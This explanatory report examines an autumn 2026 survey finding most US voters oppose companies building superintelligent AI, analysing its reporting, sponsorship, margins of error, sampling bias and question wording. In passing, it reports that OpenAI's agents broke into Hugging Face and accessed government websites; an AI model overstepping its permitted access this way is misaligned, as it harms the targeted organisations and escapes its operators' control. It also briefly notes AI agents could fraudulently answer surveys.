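# The October 2026 survey finding that most US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI

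## What the survey found and how it was reported

At the end of September 2026, Bryson Gillette, a US public affairs and communications firm, surveyed 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI that is "smarter than humans at nearly everything", from doing science to planning strategy and persuading people. The survey found that 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% believed that humans would keep little or no control over it if companies did.

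The technology news site Tech.co reported the figures on October 30, four days before the November 3 midterm elections, which would decide control of Congress. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) presented them as election news. But the interviews had taken place about a month earlier, so the figures describe opinion in September and don't reflect anything voters heard about AI in the last weeks of the campaign.

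### From two percentages to the midterms

Tech.co's article opens with the result, under the headline "US Voters Are Opposed to Superintelligent AI". That is a fair summary of 58% opposition, but it doesn't mean the other 42% were in favour. Some of them were probably undecided. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters from the same month, 52% disapproved of President Donald Trump's handling of AI policy, 19% approved and 29% were not sure. A reader who saw only the 52% and counted everyone else as a supporter would have put approval at 48%, two and a half times the real figure. Readers can avoid this mistake by checking the topline, which is pollsters' name for the overall result of each question, published with its exact wording and all the answer options.

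Mousicos then writes that many voters fear losing control of powerful AI. The closest published figure is the 61% who expect humans to lose control of a very capable machine. Most of them are presumably afraid of it too, but the survey figure measures expectation, and the reporter inferred the fear. The two percentages also don't show that voters opposed superintelligent AI *because* they expected to lose control of it. If the firm put both questions to everyone, the share who gave both answers could be anywhere from 19% (58 plus 61, minus 100) to 58%. The article also lists cyberattacks as a continuing threat among its key points, but gives no survey percentage for this.

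According to Mousicos, the data show a gap in trust between AI companies and US citizens, and an expert describes businesses as operating with a "trust deficit". Mousicos gives no percentage for this finding, so it deserves less weight than the 58% and the 61% until one can see the question and the number. The article also moves between AI companies and businesses in general, but a voter might well distrust the firms that build frontier models and still trust a shop that uses a chatbot. The article suggests that talk of job losses may be to blame, but presents this as conjecture.

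Mousicos made the survey topical by writing that, given these sentiments, AI fears could "steer the midterms in a certain direction". This is the reporter's inference. The two published figures concern what companies should build and what would happen if they built it, not voting. The article also doesn't say which direction, and it would have been hard to name one. In early October, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but few thought either major party had an advantage in handling it (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Someone who opposes superintelligent AI and sees no difference between the parties on it has no obvious way to vote on that view, unless the local candidates differ.

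Nine days before Mousicos, Johnson (2026) also connected AI with the election. In *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, an opinion piece in Time magazine, Johnson wrote that most voters do not trust the leaders of AI companies to decide in society's best interests.

### The news around the survey

The interviews took place amid a series of security incidents involving OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In July, the agents had broken into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. In late September, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had tried to get into an Australian government site. Over the weekend of September 26 and 27, it acknowledged that they had also accessed the websites of three US federal agencies. On Monday, September 28, it cancelled the release of its latest model. The New Indian Express' *Trump touts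 AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) reported that voters were putting growing pressure on lawmakers to curb or slow AI, over fears that it could displace workers and upend society.

On September 8, between the July break-in and these disclosures, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, announced on the social platform X that he was resigning over what he saw as irresponsible development, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The progressive news site Common Dreams quoted his charge that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with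 our lives'* that it was new for key people still working at Anthropic to agree publicly. One of them was Evan Hubinger, who helps lead the company's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their makers intend. Hubinger called the risk from present models low, but put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at above 10%.

About three weeks before the survey, voters could have seen the word "superintelligence" in the news alongside a warning about extinction. That may have increased opposition, but a single survey cannot show by how much, or whether the effect lasted until November.

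The alarm led to talks in Washington but no law. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill by September 10, largely because of Coxon's resignation, according to sources cited in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). Less than a week later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that Congress had essentially run out of time to act before the midterms, though a few senators were still trying. By September 28, the only step Congress could plausibly still take before the election was a fairly toothless measure on AI's electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). At the end of October, Mousicos reported that no federal AI law had passed.

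On September 29, Trump hosted more than two dozen technology leaders for lunch at the White House, including Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Trump told reporters afterwards that the executives had agreed companies should police themselves, though one chief executive who attended said Amodei had raised safety concerns. More directly relevant to the survey, Stanciuc (2026), in *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI*, also reported that Trump said he would sign an order making "super intelligence" the official US term for AI. He had first pitched the name at the United Nations the week before, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

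While Bryson Gillette was asking about superintelligent AI, the president was using nearly the same words for all AI, including the chatbots people already had on their phones. The survey's definition is far narrower. It covers only systems that outdo people at almost any mental task, including making discoveries, planning against opponents and persuading others. It does not require the system to be conscious or hostile. Respondents who took in the definition would have known that the question was about something more capable than today's consumer products, though some may still have answered with the president's meaning in mind.

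### Reading the numbers

The survey sampled registered voters, many of whom do not vote in midterm years. Pollsters studying an election therefore often survey likely voters, whom they identify by stated intention or past voting. The polling firm Data for Progress, for example, surveyed more than 1,300 likely voters in early September about a proposal in Congress to ban superintelligent AI. A sample of registered voters is reasonable for a claim about what voters think, but less suited to a claim about who will control Congress, because people who skip the election count as much in the 58% as people who vote.

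Then there is chance. A different 1,000 people would have given a slightly different result, and the margin of error is the range within which chance in drawing the sample is likely to have moved it. Pollsters usually state it at 95% confidence, meaning that if they drew many samples in the same way, about 95 in every 100 would land within the margin of the true figure. For a simple random sample the margin is roughly

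1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where *p* is the share of people giving an answer and *n* is the number of interviews. Pollsters tend to quote the margin for *p* = 0.5, where it is widest. In an earlier survey, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm gave a margin of ±2.2% for 2,000 interviews, and the formula yields the same number. Halving the sample to 1,000 widens the margin to about 3.1 percentage points, which would place opposition somewhere between 55% and 61%.

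That is the best case, because pollsters usually weight responses, counting some people more heavily so that the sample resembles the population, and weighting tends to add uncertainty. *Trump and AI*, with almost the same number of respondents, has a stated margin of 4.0%. A margin of that size would still put the lower end at 54%, a majority, so sampling chance is unlikely to explain the headline result. A biased sample or a leading question could distort the result more, and the margin of error covers neither.

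Salience, meaning how much an issue weighs with voters when they choose a candidate rather than which side of it they take, matters most for Tech.co's claim about the midterms. Voters can hold a view on an issue without giving it much weight. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, and 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Yet Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all the voters polled thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI as a top issue, which leaves only about 2% who thought it was likely and did name AI.

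If people can expect extinction and still vote on other issues, we can infer little about how they will vote from 58% opposition to a technology. The Argument's poll predates the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, and AI may have mattered more to voters by the autumn. But we would need separate evidence to show that, since the survey question was about whether companies should build superintelligent AI.

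A careful reader of Tech.co's story would want to know who ran the survey, who paid for it and how the firm found its 1,000 voters. They would also want to know what the firm asked, which answers people could choose from, and whether different wording would have changed the result. Surveys by other organisations, including those that ask about banning or slowing advanced AI, may or may not agree with the figure. The reader would also want to know whether the opposition comes from fear of losing control, worry about jobs, distrust of the companies or something else. Finally, they would ask whether those worries changed how anyone voted on November 3, and whether the candidates gave voters a choice on the matter.

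## Who ran the survey and how far its sample can be trusted

Bryson Gillette is mainly a communications firm, and polling is one of several services it sells. Bill Burton founded it in 2020 and is still its chief executive. He was national press secretary for Barack Obama's first presidential campaign and then a deputy White House press secretary. The firm's president, Larry Browning, is also its chief lawyer. According to its staff biographies, the firm has more than 40 people, many of them from Democratic campaigns and offices. In a press release, Bryson Gillette (2024) announced a partner agency that lobbies Congress, the White House and federal agencies for clients.

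The firm describes its business as public affairs. Bryson Gillette's *Public Affairs Consulting for High-Stakes Communications* defines this as influencing particular decisions by legislators, regulators, funders and voters, whereas public relations means managing a client's general reputation. Most of the firm's clients are nonprofits, advocacy groups, foundations and political campaigns. On technology, it has often worked for critics of the industry, including the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen. Four staff members, two of them researchers, have biographies that mention work on AI safety. But the firm also offers its services to technology organisations dealing with AI governance.

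Bryson Gillette's research arm, Bryson Gillette Insights, runs focus groups, surveys and randomised trials of advertisements, in which researchers show different people different messages and measure which one persuades. In *From Insight to Impact Without the Handoff*, the firm promises clients "precise numbers you can take to media, coalition partners, or policymakers". Lindsey Mears, who led the research on the superintelligence survey, is a senior director there. According to her profile on the firm's site, *Lindsey Mears*, she started in campaign polling in Washington and went on to work for progressive campaigns, unions, energy corporations and government agencies. She specialises in developing messages and working out which audiences will respond to them.

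A firm like this has good reason to want accurate figures, since a client who plans a campaign on flattering numbers will waste money. Its line of work is therefore no reason to think that it made up the 58%. But accurate figures can still mislead, because whoever commissions a survey can choose a question likely to get an answer useful to them, and can publish only the two most striking results out of twenty. The firm's line of work is therefore a reason to want the full questionnaire.

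### Who paid for it

Bryson Gillette ran its earlier survey on advanced AI from September 29 to October 5, 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, published the results two weeks later in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The methodology slide doesn't list a client, but the institute published the survey as its own research, so it presumably commissioned or paid for the work.

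No sponsor of the 2026 survey has been identified. The same firm carried out the 2025 and 2026 surveys, at the same time of year and on much the same subject, but that isn't evidence that the same organisation paid for both. Bryson Gillette has other clients with an interest in AI, and communications firms sometimes pay for surveys themselves to get into the news. The 2025 survey also covered all adults rather than just voters.

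The firm places itself in "the progressive space", but that doesn't settle which way a sponsor might lean, because wariness of AI companies doesn't follow party lines. By April 2026, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders had both endorsed a declaration of AI policy priorities, which labour unions and a conservative think tank had also signed (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

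### What a pollster should disclose

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for US pollsters, sets the usual standard. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which its members amended in June, applies in principle to all survey researchers, including non-members. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) begins with how the researchers collected the data, who sponsored the work and who conducted it. If the money originally came from someone other than the sponsor, the pollster should name that source too. Otherwise, a donor could stay hidden by funding a survey through a group with a neutral name.

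AAPOR also expects pollsters to disclose the exact wording of the questions and answer options, along with any text shown beforehand that might have influenced respondents. *What Information Should I Include When I Publish a Report?*, a summary on the website of the survey software company OneClickSurvey, also lists the population, the pool the sample was drawn from, recruitment, sample size, dates and sampling error among the requirements. AAPOR expects pollsters to explain the weighting too. They can meet the standard either by publishing these items or by being ready to supply them immediately.

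Tech.co links to the firm's own report under the name "powershift", but web searches found no copy. Items marked "Not found" in the table may well be in that report, so the firm didn't necessarily withhold them.

| What a pollster should disclose | The 2026 survey |
|---|---|
| Who carried it out | Published: Bryson Gillette, with Mears as lead researcher |
| Sponsor and original source of funds | Not found |
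| Exact questions and answer options | Not found, apart from the definition of superintelligent AI |
| Population and sample size | Published: 1,000 US registered voters |
| Where the sample came from and how the firm recruited it | Not found |
| Method of interview (online, phone or text message) | Not found |
| Dates | Partly published: end of September 2026 |
| Weighting | Not found |
| Margin of error | Not found |

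The missing margin of error is the least serious gap, because readers can estimate it from the sample size. The recruitment method and question wording are much harder to guess, and either could affect the results more than sampling error.

The 2025 survey gives some idea of what the firm usually publishes. Bryson Gillette gave the exact dates and the margin of error, and explained that people had answered online after being reached by text message or through a panel. On weighting, the firm wrote only that it had adjusted the sample to represent the national population. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026), by contrast, lists the characteristics used for weighting (age, gender, region, race or ethnicity, education and 2024 presidential vote) and the source of the population figures for each. Readers can use that list to check whether a sample had, for instance, too many graduates. The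 2025 slides are also inconsistent about who took part, describing a survey of adults but calling the same people "voters" on one slide. For the 2026 survey, it would help to know whether the firm checked registration against official voter files or took respondents' word for it.

### How much chance could have moved the result

The plain formula for a simple random sample, filled in for the 58%, gives a margin of about 3.1 points:

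1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 1000) ≈ 0.031

The square root on its own, about 1.6 points, is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure.

But the formula assumes that every respondent counts equally, and in a weighted survey they don't. Suppose that young men are 10% of registered voters but only 5% of the sample. The pollster can count each of them twice, which corrects their share. The cost is that the result now leans heavily on a few people, and if those few happen to be unusual the error doubles along with them. The design effect measures this cost. It is the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance of a result (the square of its standard error) over that of a simple random sample. For weighting alone, statisticians often approximate it as

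n × (sum of the squared weights) / (sum of the weights)²

where *n* is the number of interviews. If everybody has the same weight, the answer is 1. If half of 1,000 people have a weight of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, it comes to 1.25, and the survey is then only as precise as a simple random sample of 800.

We can't calculate the design effect for the 2026 survey without the firm's weights, so we use one from another survey. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters in June, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 3.09 points. The ratio of the two margins is 1.36, which we square to get a design effect of 1.85, because the design effect applies to variance. If Bryson Gillette's survey has the same design effect, the margin on its 58% widens from 3.1 points to 4.2, for a range of roughly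 54% to 62%. Its 1,000 interviews would then be about as precise as a simple random sample of 540.

The choice of comparison survey makes little difference. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) includes a much larger sample of 3,969 people with a margin of error of 2.1 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.8. The institute is an advocate too, whose stated aim is to reduce risks from superintelligence, but pollsters with no such aim get similar values. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) had a margin of 4.1 points for 1,036 adults, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports its design effect directly. The highest value comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), a February survey of 1,004 likely voters with a margin of 4.7 points.

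| Survey supplying the design effect | Design effect | Range for 58% of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None (simple random sample) | 1.00 | 54.9% to 61.1% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1.68 | 54.0% to 62.0% |
| AP-NORC | 1.81 | 53.9% to 62.1% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | 1.85 | 53.8% to 62.2% |
| Future of Life Institute, February | 2.31 | 53.4% to 62.6% |

The whole range is above 50% in every row. For the lower end to reach 50%, the design effect would have to be nearly 7, which would make the survey about as informative as 146 interviews. Chance is a very poor explanation for the majority, because if exactly half of registered voters opposed superintelligent AI, a survey with a design effect of 1.85 would show 58% or more opposed about once in 10,000 tries.

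Sampling error could easily explain smaller differences, such as the 3-point gap between the 58% who oppose building superintelligent AI and the 61% who expect little or no human control. Results for each party would be even less precise. The sample included about 350 Democrats, so the margin of error for Democrats alone would be around 7 points.

If the firm's full report gives a margin of error, it may well be the smaller one, which ignores weighting. In 2025 Bryson Gillette gave the plain formula's margin although it had weighted the sample. A design effect of 1.85 would have widened that margin from 2.2 points to 3.0. Pollsters commonly report the plain margin. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) gives the plain 3.1 points for a lightly weighted online sample. So when two surveys of the same size have different margins, the wider margin may just mean that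 the pollster counted the effect of weighting.

### Errors that the margin leaves out

All of this concerns random error. Bias pushes results in the same direction each time, and interviewing more people doesn't reduce it. A bias of 8 points would be enough to erase the majority. For that to happen, about 80 of the 1,000 respondents would have to be opponents interviewed in place of people who don't oppose superintelligent AI. Even then, opponents could outnumber supporters, since some voters are probably undecided.

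Such a bias would most likely come from how respondents were recruited. Many online surveys use opt-in panels, pools of people who signed up to take surveys, often for small rewards. For a probability-based panel, such as the one the Annenberg Public Policy Center used, the pollster instead picks people at random from the population and invites them to join. Bryson Gillette described all its 2025 respondents as "randomly selected", but a random draw from an opt-in panel reliably represents only the people who joined that panel.

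Weighting partly corrects this. If a panel has too few older people, the pollster can count the older members more heavily. But this works only if they think like older people who aren't on the panel, and there is reason to doubt that on a question about AI. People who take surveys online are probably more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education. In the firm's 2025 survey, daily users of AI were among the groups most likely to support unrestricted development. If the 2026 sample had too many of them, it would have understated opposition. Recruitment by text message could have overstated opposition if the message mentioned AI and drew more replies from people worried about it.

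The recruitment method matters so much because the more voters it misses, the less they would have to differ from the rest to bring total opposition down to 50%. If a fifth of registered voters would never turn up in a sample like this one, and 58% of the rest are opposed, opposition among the missing fifth would have to be as low as 18%. A 40-point gap between people who are otherwise alike in age, education and past vote seems unlikely. But if the sample missed half of all voters, opposition of 42% among them would be enough, which is much easier to imagine.

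Some respondents don't read the questions, or lie about who they are to collect the reward. Pollsters try to catch them with attention checks, which are questions with an obvious right answer. Both the AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute adjusted their weights according to whether respondents passed. It is unknown whether Bryson Gillette did something similar in 2026.

Careless answers would not necessarily have inflated the 58%. If 100 of the 1,000 respondents had clicked at random among "support", "oppose" and "not sure", about 33 of them would have chosen "oppose". Removing all 100 would leave 547 opponents among 900 people, or 61%, so random clicking would have made the published figure too low. Bad respondents could have created the majority only if they leaned heavily towards "oppose". It would take 160 of them, or 16% of the sample, if they all chose "oppose", and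 about 270 if 80% did.

AI systems that answer surveys are more worrying, because their answers need not be random. An AI agent that can use a web browser can fill in a questionnaire, and attention checks meant for bored humans are unlikely to stop it. Somebody who runs hundreds of copies to collect rewards may not care what they answer, but copies of one model will tend to give similar answers, so their errors add up instead of cancelling out. Somebody with a political motive could instruct them to oppose. The threshold is the same 160 interviews. That would be a lot of fraud for a single survey, and there is no sign of it here, but one can't rule it out without knowing where the sample came from. AAPOR's current list of disclosures mentions AI-assisted interviewing, which an undated version of AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards* leaves out of the same passage, but this covers AI that asks the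 questions rather than AI that answers them.

Several smaller biases could also add up. Four points from recruitment and four from fraudulent answers would distort the result as much as a single eight-point bias. But they would all have to overstate opposition, and at least two of the likely ones, too many keen AI users in the sample and careless clicking, understate it.

The last source of error is that some registered voters stayed home on November 3, which matters only for Tech.co's claim about the midterms. If six in ten voted, opposition among them could be as low as 50% only if it was 70% among those who stayed home.

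Gaps of that size occur, but the closest available evidence shows a gap in the opposite direction. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), from a progressive advocacy group, asked whether AI could be used in dangerous ways within a few years, such as for developing weapons. Of all 2,000 adults, 63% said yes, compared with 66% of the 1,700 registered voters. This implies that only about 46% of the 300 unregistered adults said yes, roughly 20 points lower than among registered voters, and nearly a third of the unregistered group were unsure. That group is small, and rounding alone could shift its figure by 6 points. People who never registered may also differ from people who registered and then skipped a midterm. But if the two groups are similar on this issue, opposition to superintelligent AI among people who voted in November was somewhat higher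 than 58%.

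## How the question was worded and how much wording matters

Tech.co's article doesn't put the survey question or the definition of superintelligent AI in quotation marks. The definition is probably close to the questionnaire's wording because it gives specific examples (research, strategy and persuasion), though the reporter may have shortened it. The article describes the question more loosely. "Oppose" may have been one of the answer options, the reporter may have combined "strongly oppose" and "somewhat oppose", or respondents may have disagreed with a statement that companies should build superintelligent AI. The 61% result for "little or no control" also looks like two answers added together.

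Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey shows how much a short paraphrase can leave out. It defined "Superhuman AI" as systems that far exceed the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks, and gave six examples. Respondents also read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build it, and that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. They were then told that proponents expected "enormous benefits" and critics warned of "extreme risks". A reporter could fairly summarize all this as "AI smarter than humans at nearly everything", but readers would not know that respondents had just read about extreme risks. If the 2026 survey had a similar introduction, the 58% describes people who, unlike most voters, had just read a summary of the debate.

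### What the definition, "companies" and "building" leave open

The examples in a definition affect what people picture. Scientific research may bring new medicines to mind, while persuasion sounds more like manipulation. The 2025 survey's list of examples didn't include persuasion but included AI that improves itself. In that survey, 67% of adults thought that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% thought that the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to. At least 33% must have thought both, and their answer to a question about building it could easily depend on which reason they had in mind.

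Two earlier surveys suggest how much the description of AI in a question might matter. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 48% of US adults expected AI to do more good than harm. A few months earlier, Monmouth University had found that only 9% did. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can "think for themselves", which Rethink Priorities thought might make people imagine hostile machines. The surveys also offered different answer options, so the description may explain only part of the gap.

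The word "companies" may also matter, because a voter who opposes companies building superintelligent AI might accept a project run by a government or by scientists from many countries. When Bryson Gillette asked in 2025 who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. But other voters would trust a government with superintelligence even less than they trust a company, so naming a different builder wouldn't necessarily reduce opposition.

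At least in Tech.co's account, the question gave no date or condition for "building" superintelligent AI. Someone who would accept it in 20 years, or once researchers had proved it safe, must decide whether that counts as support or opposition. People can also oppose companies building it without wanting to make it illegal.

### Five positions that headlines run together

Headlines about AI surveys often treat the following positions as one. They would have quite different consequences for the companies.

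| Position | What it would mean for companies | What would let building go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing that companies build it | Public disapproval, with no particular law | Depends on the voter's reason: a different builder, for example, or better safeguards |
| Wanting it banned | The law forbids building it | Repeal of the law |
| Wanting a pause | Work stops for now | The end of a fixed period, or a condition being met |
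| Wanting it built only once proved safe | Companies must wait for proof, but can do safety research | Proof that satisfies whoever judges it |
| Wanting it regulated | Work continues under rules | Following the rules |

A retired naval officer might think superintelligent AI is too dangerous for private firms and that only a government laboratory should build it, if anyone does. She might also think a US ban would give China the lead. She would tell Bryson Gillette that she opposes companies building it, and tell another pollster who asked about a ban that she opposes one. Her views are consistent, but anyone who reports the 58% as support for a ban is counting her as a supporter of a policy she opposes.

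Many people hold several of these positions at once. In the 2025 survey, nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until AI is proved safe. More than a third must have supported both. Some questions also combine positions. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) covers a bill that includes both a pause and a ban on superintelligence, so we can't tell from the 68% how many voters wanted each part. In the same month as the Bryson Gillette survey, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

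The 58% is hard to interpret mainly because a choice between "support" and "oppose" has no answer that fits people who would wait for proof of safety. A 2025 Bryson Gillette survey let respondents say that superhuman AI should never be developed, that it should be developed only once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable, or that development should go ahead through normal business or as quickly as possible. About 30% chose "never" and another 34% chose to wait for confirmation. If the same respondents had been asked only whether they supported or opposed development, opposition could have been anywhere from 30% to 64%, assuming everyone else was in favour or undecided. The 58% is near the top of that range, as we would expect if most of those who wanted to wait answered "oppose". The comparison is rough because the earlier survey covered all adults, not just voters, and took place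 a year before.

### How the alternative changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute tested the effect of different alternatives in a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, recruited through opt-in panels, and published the full wording of its questions. The institute advocates AI regulation, and its paper *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) argues that voters want binding safety standards.

In one question, voters chose between no regulation and a ban on building AI more powerful than today's. The ban, which would last until research had proved such systems safe, won by 63% to 17%. In another question, voters chose between nearly the same ban and "regulatory guardrails", which would require companies to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models. The guardrails won by 66% to 21%.

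The AI Policy Institute doesn't indicate that either question went to only part of the sample. If everyone answered both, at least 42% of voters chose the ban over no regulation but didn't choose it over guardrails. Those answers can be consistent, because a voter can prefer guardrails to a ban and a ban to no regulation. The institute thinks the 63% reflects opposition to an unregulated industry more than support for a ban.

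Some of the 58% who answered "oppose" in Bryson Gillette's survey may likewise be willing to accept superintelligent AI under strict rules. The question didn't mention the rules companies would work under, so respondents had to imagine them. In September 2026 there was no federal AI law, and the news was full of AI agents breaking into websites, so some voters may have pictured companies building superintelligence under those conditions.

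The institute found a smaller shift when it asked about data centres, which house the computers that run AI. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% preferred to ban new data centres from their community. When the alternative came with mandatory safeguards, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the regulated data centre. Unlike superintelligence, a data centre may draw objections because of its electricity use or noise. The safeguards also included help for workers, such as retraining, which could have attracted voters who don't worry about AI safety. The 19-point drop is therefore good evidence that the alternative offered affects people's answers, though it is a poor estimate of how far the 58% would fall.

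The institute also asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% to 78%.

| What voters were asked | For oversight | Against, or for the lighter option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| Formal safety review or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
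| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Support or oppose mandatory safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
| Support or oppose a formal review before release | 65% | 19% |
| Support or oppose government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% |

The questions asked about different policies, so wording alone may not explain the 19-point range. Voters may like mandatory safety tests more than tests for national security. The fairest comparison is between the two questions about a formal review. Support was 68% when voters chose between the review and light-touch oversight, and 65% when they read arguments for and against it. That 3-point gap is small enough to be due to chance.

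The most popular result, 78% for mandatory standards, came from one of the questions worded most favorably to regulation. The standards option mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control. Neither option mentioned that standards might cost money or slow innovation, although the three support-or-oppose questions did include objections.

In another of the institute's questions, which was much closer to Bryson Gillette's, 82% of voters agreed that AI companies should not build systems smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them", and 8% disagreed. Both questions were about companies building similar technology, yet this result is 24 points higher than Bryson Gillette's 58%. The condition about control probably explains much of the difference, because people who favour superintelligent AI in the long run can also agree with the statement. The question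 also included no counterargument, and asking people whether they agree with a statement tends to increase agreement by itself.

### Agreement bias and neutral wording

Agreement bias is the tendency of some respondents to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. Researchers can detect it by asking people about both a statement and its opposite. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reported a survey of 1,099 US adults that did this. The exact statements, given in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), were "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and the same sentence with "oppose" in place of "support".

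*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 71% agreed with a statement supporting slowing AI, but 37% agreed with one opposing it. These figures exclude people with no opinion, so 63% disagreed with the opposing statement. Support for slowing AI was therefore 71% or 63%, depending on the wording. Because 71% and 37% add up to 108%, at least about 8% must have agreed with both statements.

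We can't tell whether agreement bias affected the 58%, or in which direction. It would have raised measured opposition if Bryson Gillette asked people whether they agreed that companies should not build superintelligent AI, and lowered it if the question was whether they agreed that companies should. A plain choice between "support" and "oppose" would largely avoid the problem.

The background that pollsters give can also affect answers. In spring 2023, technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause on some AI research. The polling firm YouGov asked Americans about such a pause in three ways and found 58% to 61% in favour and 19% to 23% against. Rethink Priorities then asked 2,444 adults a more neutral version and found 51% in favour and 25% against. Its question mentioned only "some" technology leaders and added that others disagreed, whereas one of YouGov's questions had mentioned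 more than 1,000 signatories.

Neutral wording is a plausible reason for the drop of 7 to 10 points, but probably not the only one. One of YouGov's versions included a short opposing statement, and 60% of respondents were still in favour. The two organisations also drew their samples from different panels. A few months later, Pauketat and colleagues repeated YouGov's question about a six-month pause and found 69% support, so a new sample and a few more months of news changed the result about as much as Rethink Priorities' rewording did.

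Openly leading questions can have larger effects. In a British experiment about leaving the European Convention on Human Rights, YouGov found that wording that favoured leaving shifted the result by 18 points from a neutral version, and wording that favoured staying shifted it by 13. AI surveys sometimes use leading language too. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, criticised a Blue Rose Research survey for describing an economy "already rigged for the elite" and then reporting that 64% agreed. The Bryson Gillette question is less loaded in Tech.co's account, though a neutral question can still follow a leading introduction.

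### Views that people form on the spot

Wording tends to matter most when people haven't thought much about a subject. In its 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities warned that surveys about AI risk might be collecting "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up because somebody asked. In that survey, 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. AI has been in the news far more since then, but Jain reported in June 2026 that few voters made it a top issue, even when they thought it could end humanity.

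People can also have different things in mind when they answer the same question. Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, asked 500 US adults in October 2025 whether AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. Overall, 50% agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking of. Those who had considered only the effects on individuals agreed by 62% to 10%, while those who had also considered society disagreed by 39% to 31%. This suggests that a vague question about "AI" mixes judgements of chatbots with judgements of the technology's future, a problem that Bryson Gillette's definition should have reduced. It doesn't prove that thinking about society turned people against AI, since people who already disliked it may have been more likely to bring up society.

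Evidence also suggests that some concern about superintelligence is informed. In 2025 Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI could already do. Among the highest scorers, 77% considered the danger of AI becoming impossible to control a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 52% of the lowest scorers. However, people who wanted to prevent or delay superhuman AI were also more likely than average to say they knew little or nothing about AI. Opposition may therefore come from both informed worry and unfamiliarity with AI.

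Some voters certainly feel strongly about AI. When the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, invited written comments in its own survey, it received dozens of negative ones about AI and very few positive ones. One parent wrote that ChatGPT had turned their daughter against her family. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, the institute concludes that many Americans hate AI with a passion that is hard to capture with multiple-choice answers. People with strong feelings are more likely to comment, and the institute didn't formally count the comments. Even so, different wording is unlikely to sway people like that parent, so some of the 58% are probably firm in their view.

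### How far the 58% could move

Reversing the statement changed support for slowing AI by 8 points, and more neutral wording may have reduced support for a pause by up to 10. If another pollster asked about companies building superintelligent AI in different but fair words, changes of that size would put opposition somewhere between 48% and 68%.

How the survey treated undecided voters could produce much the same range. If Bryson Gillette offered no "not sure" option, the result was 58% to 42% against. Adding an option that drew a fifth of each side would change that to 46% to 34%. If the firm did offer one and 15% chose it, excluding those voters would raise opposition to 68%.

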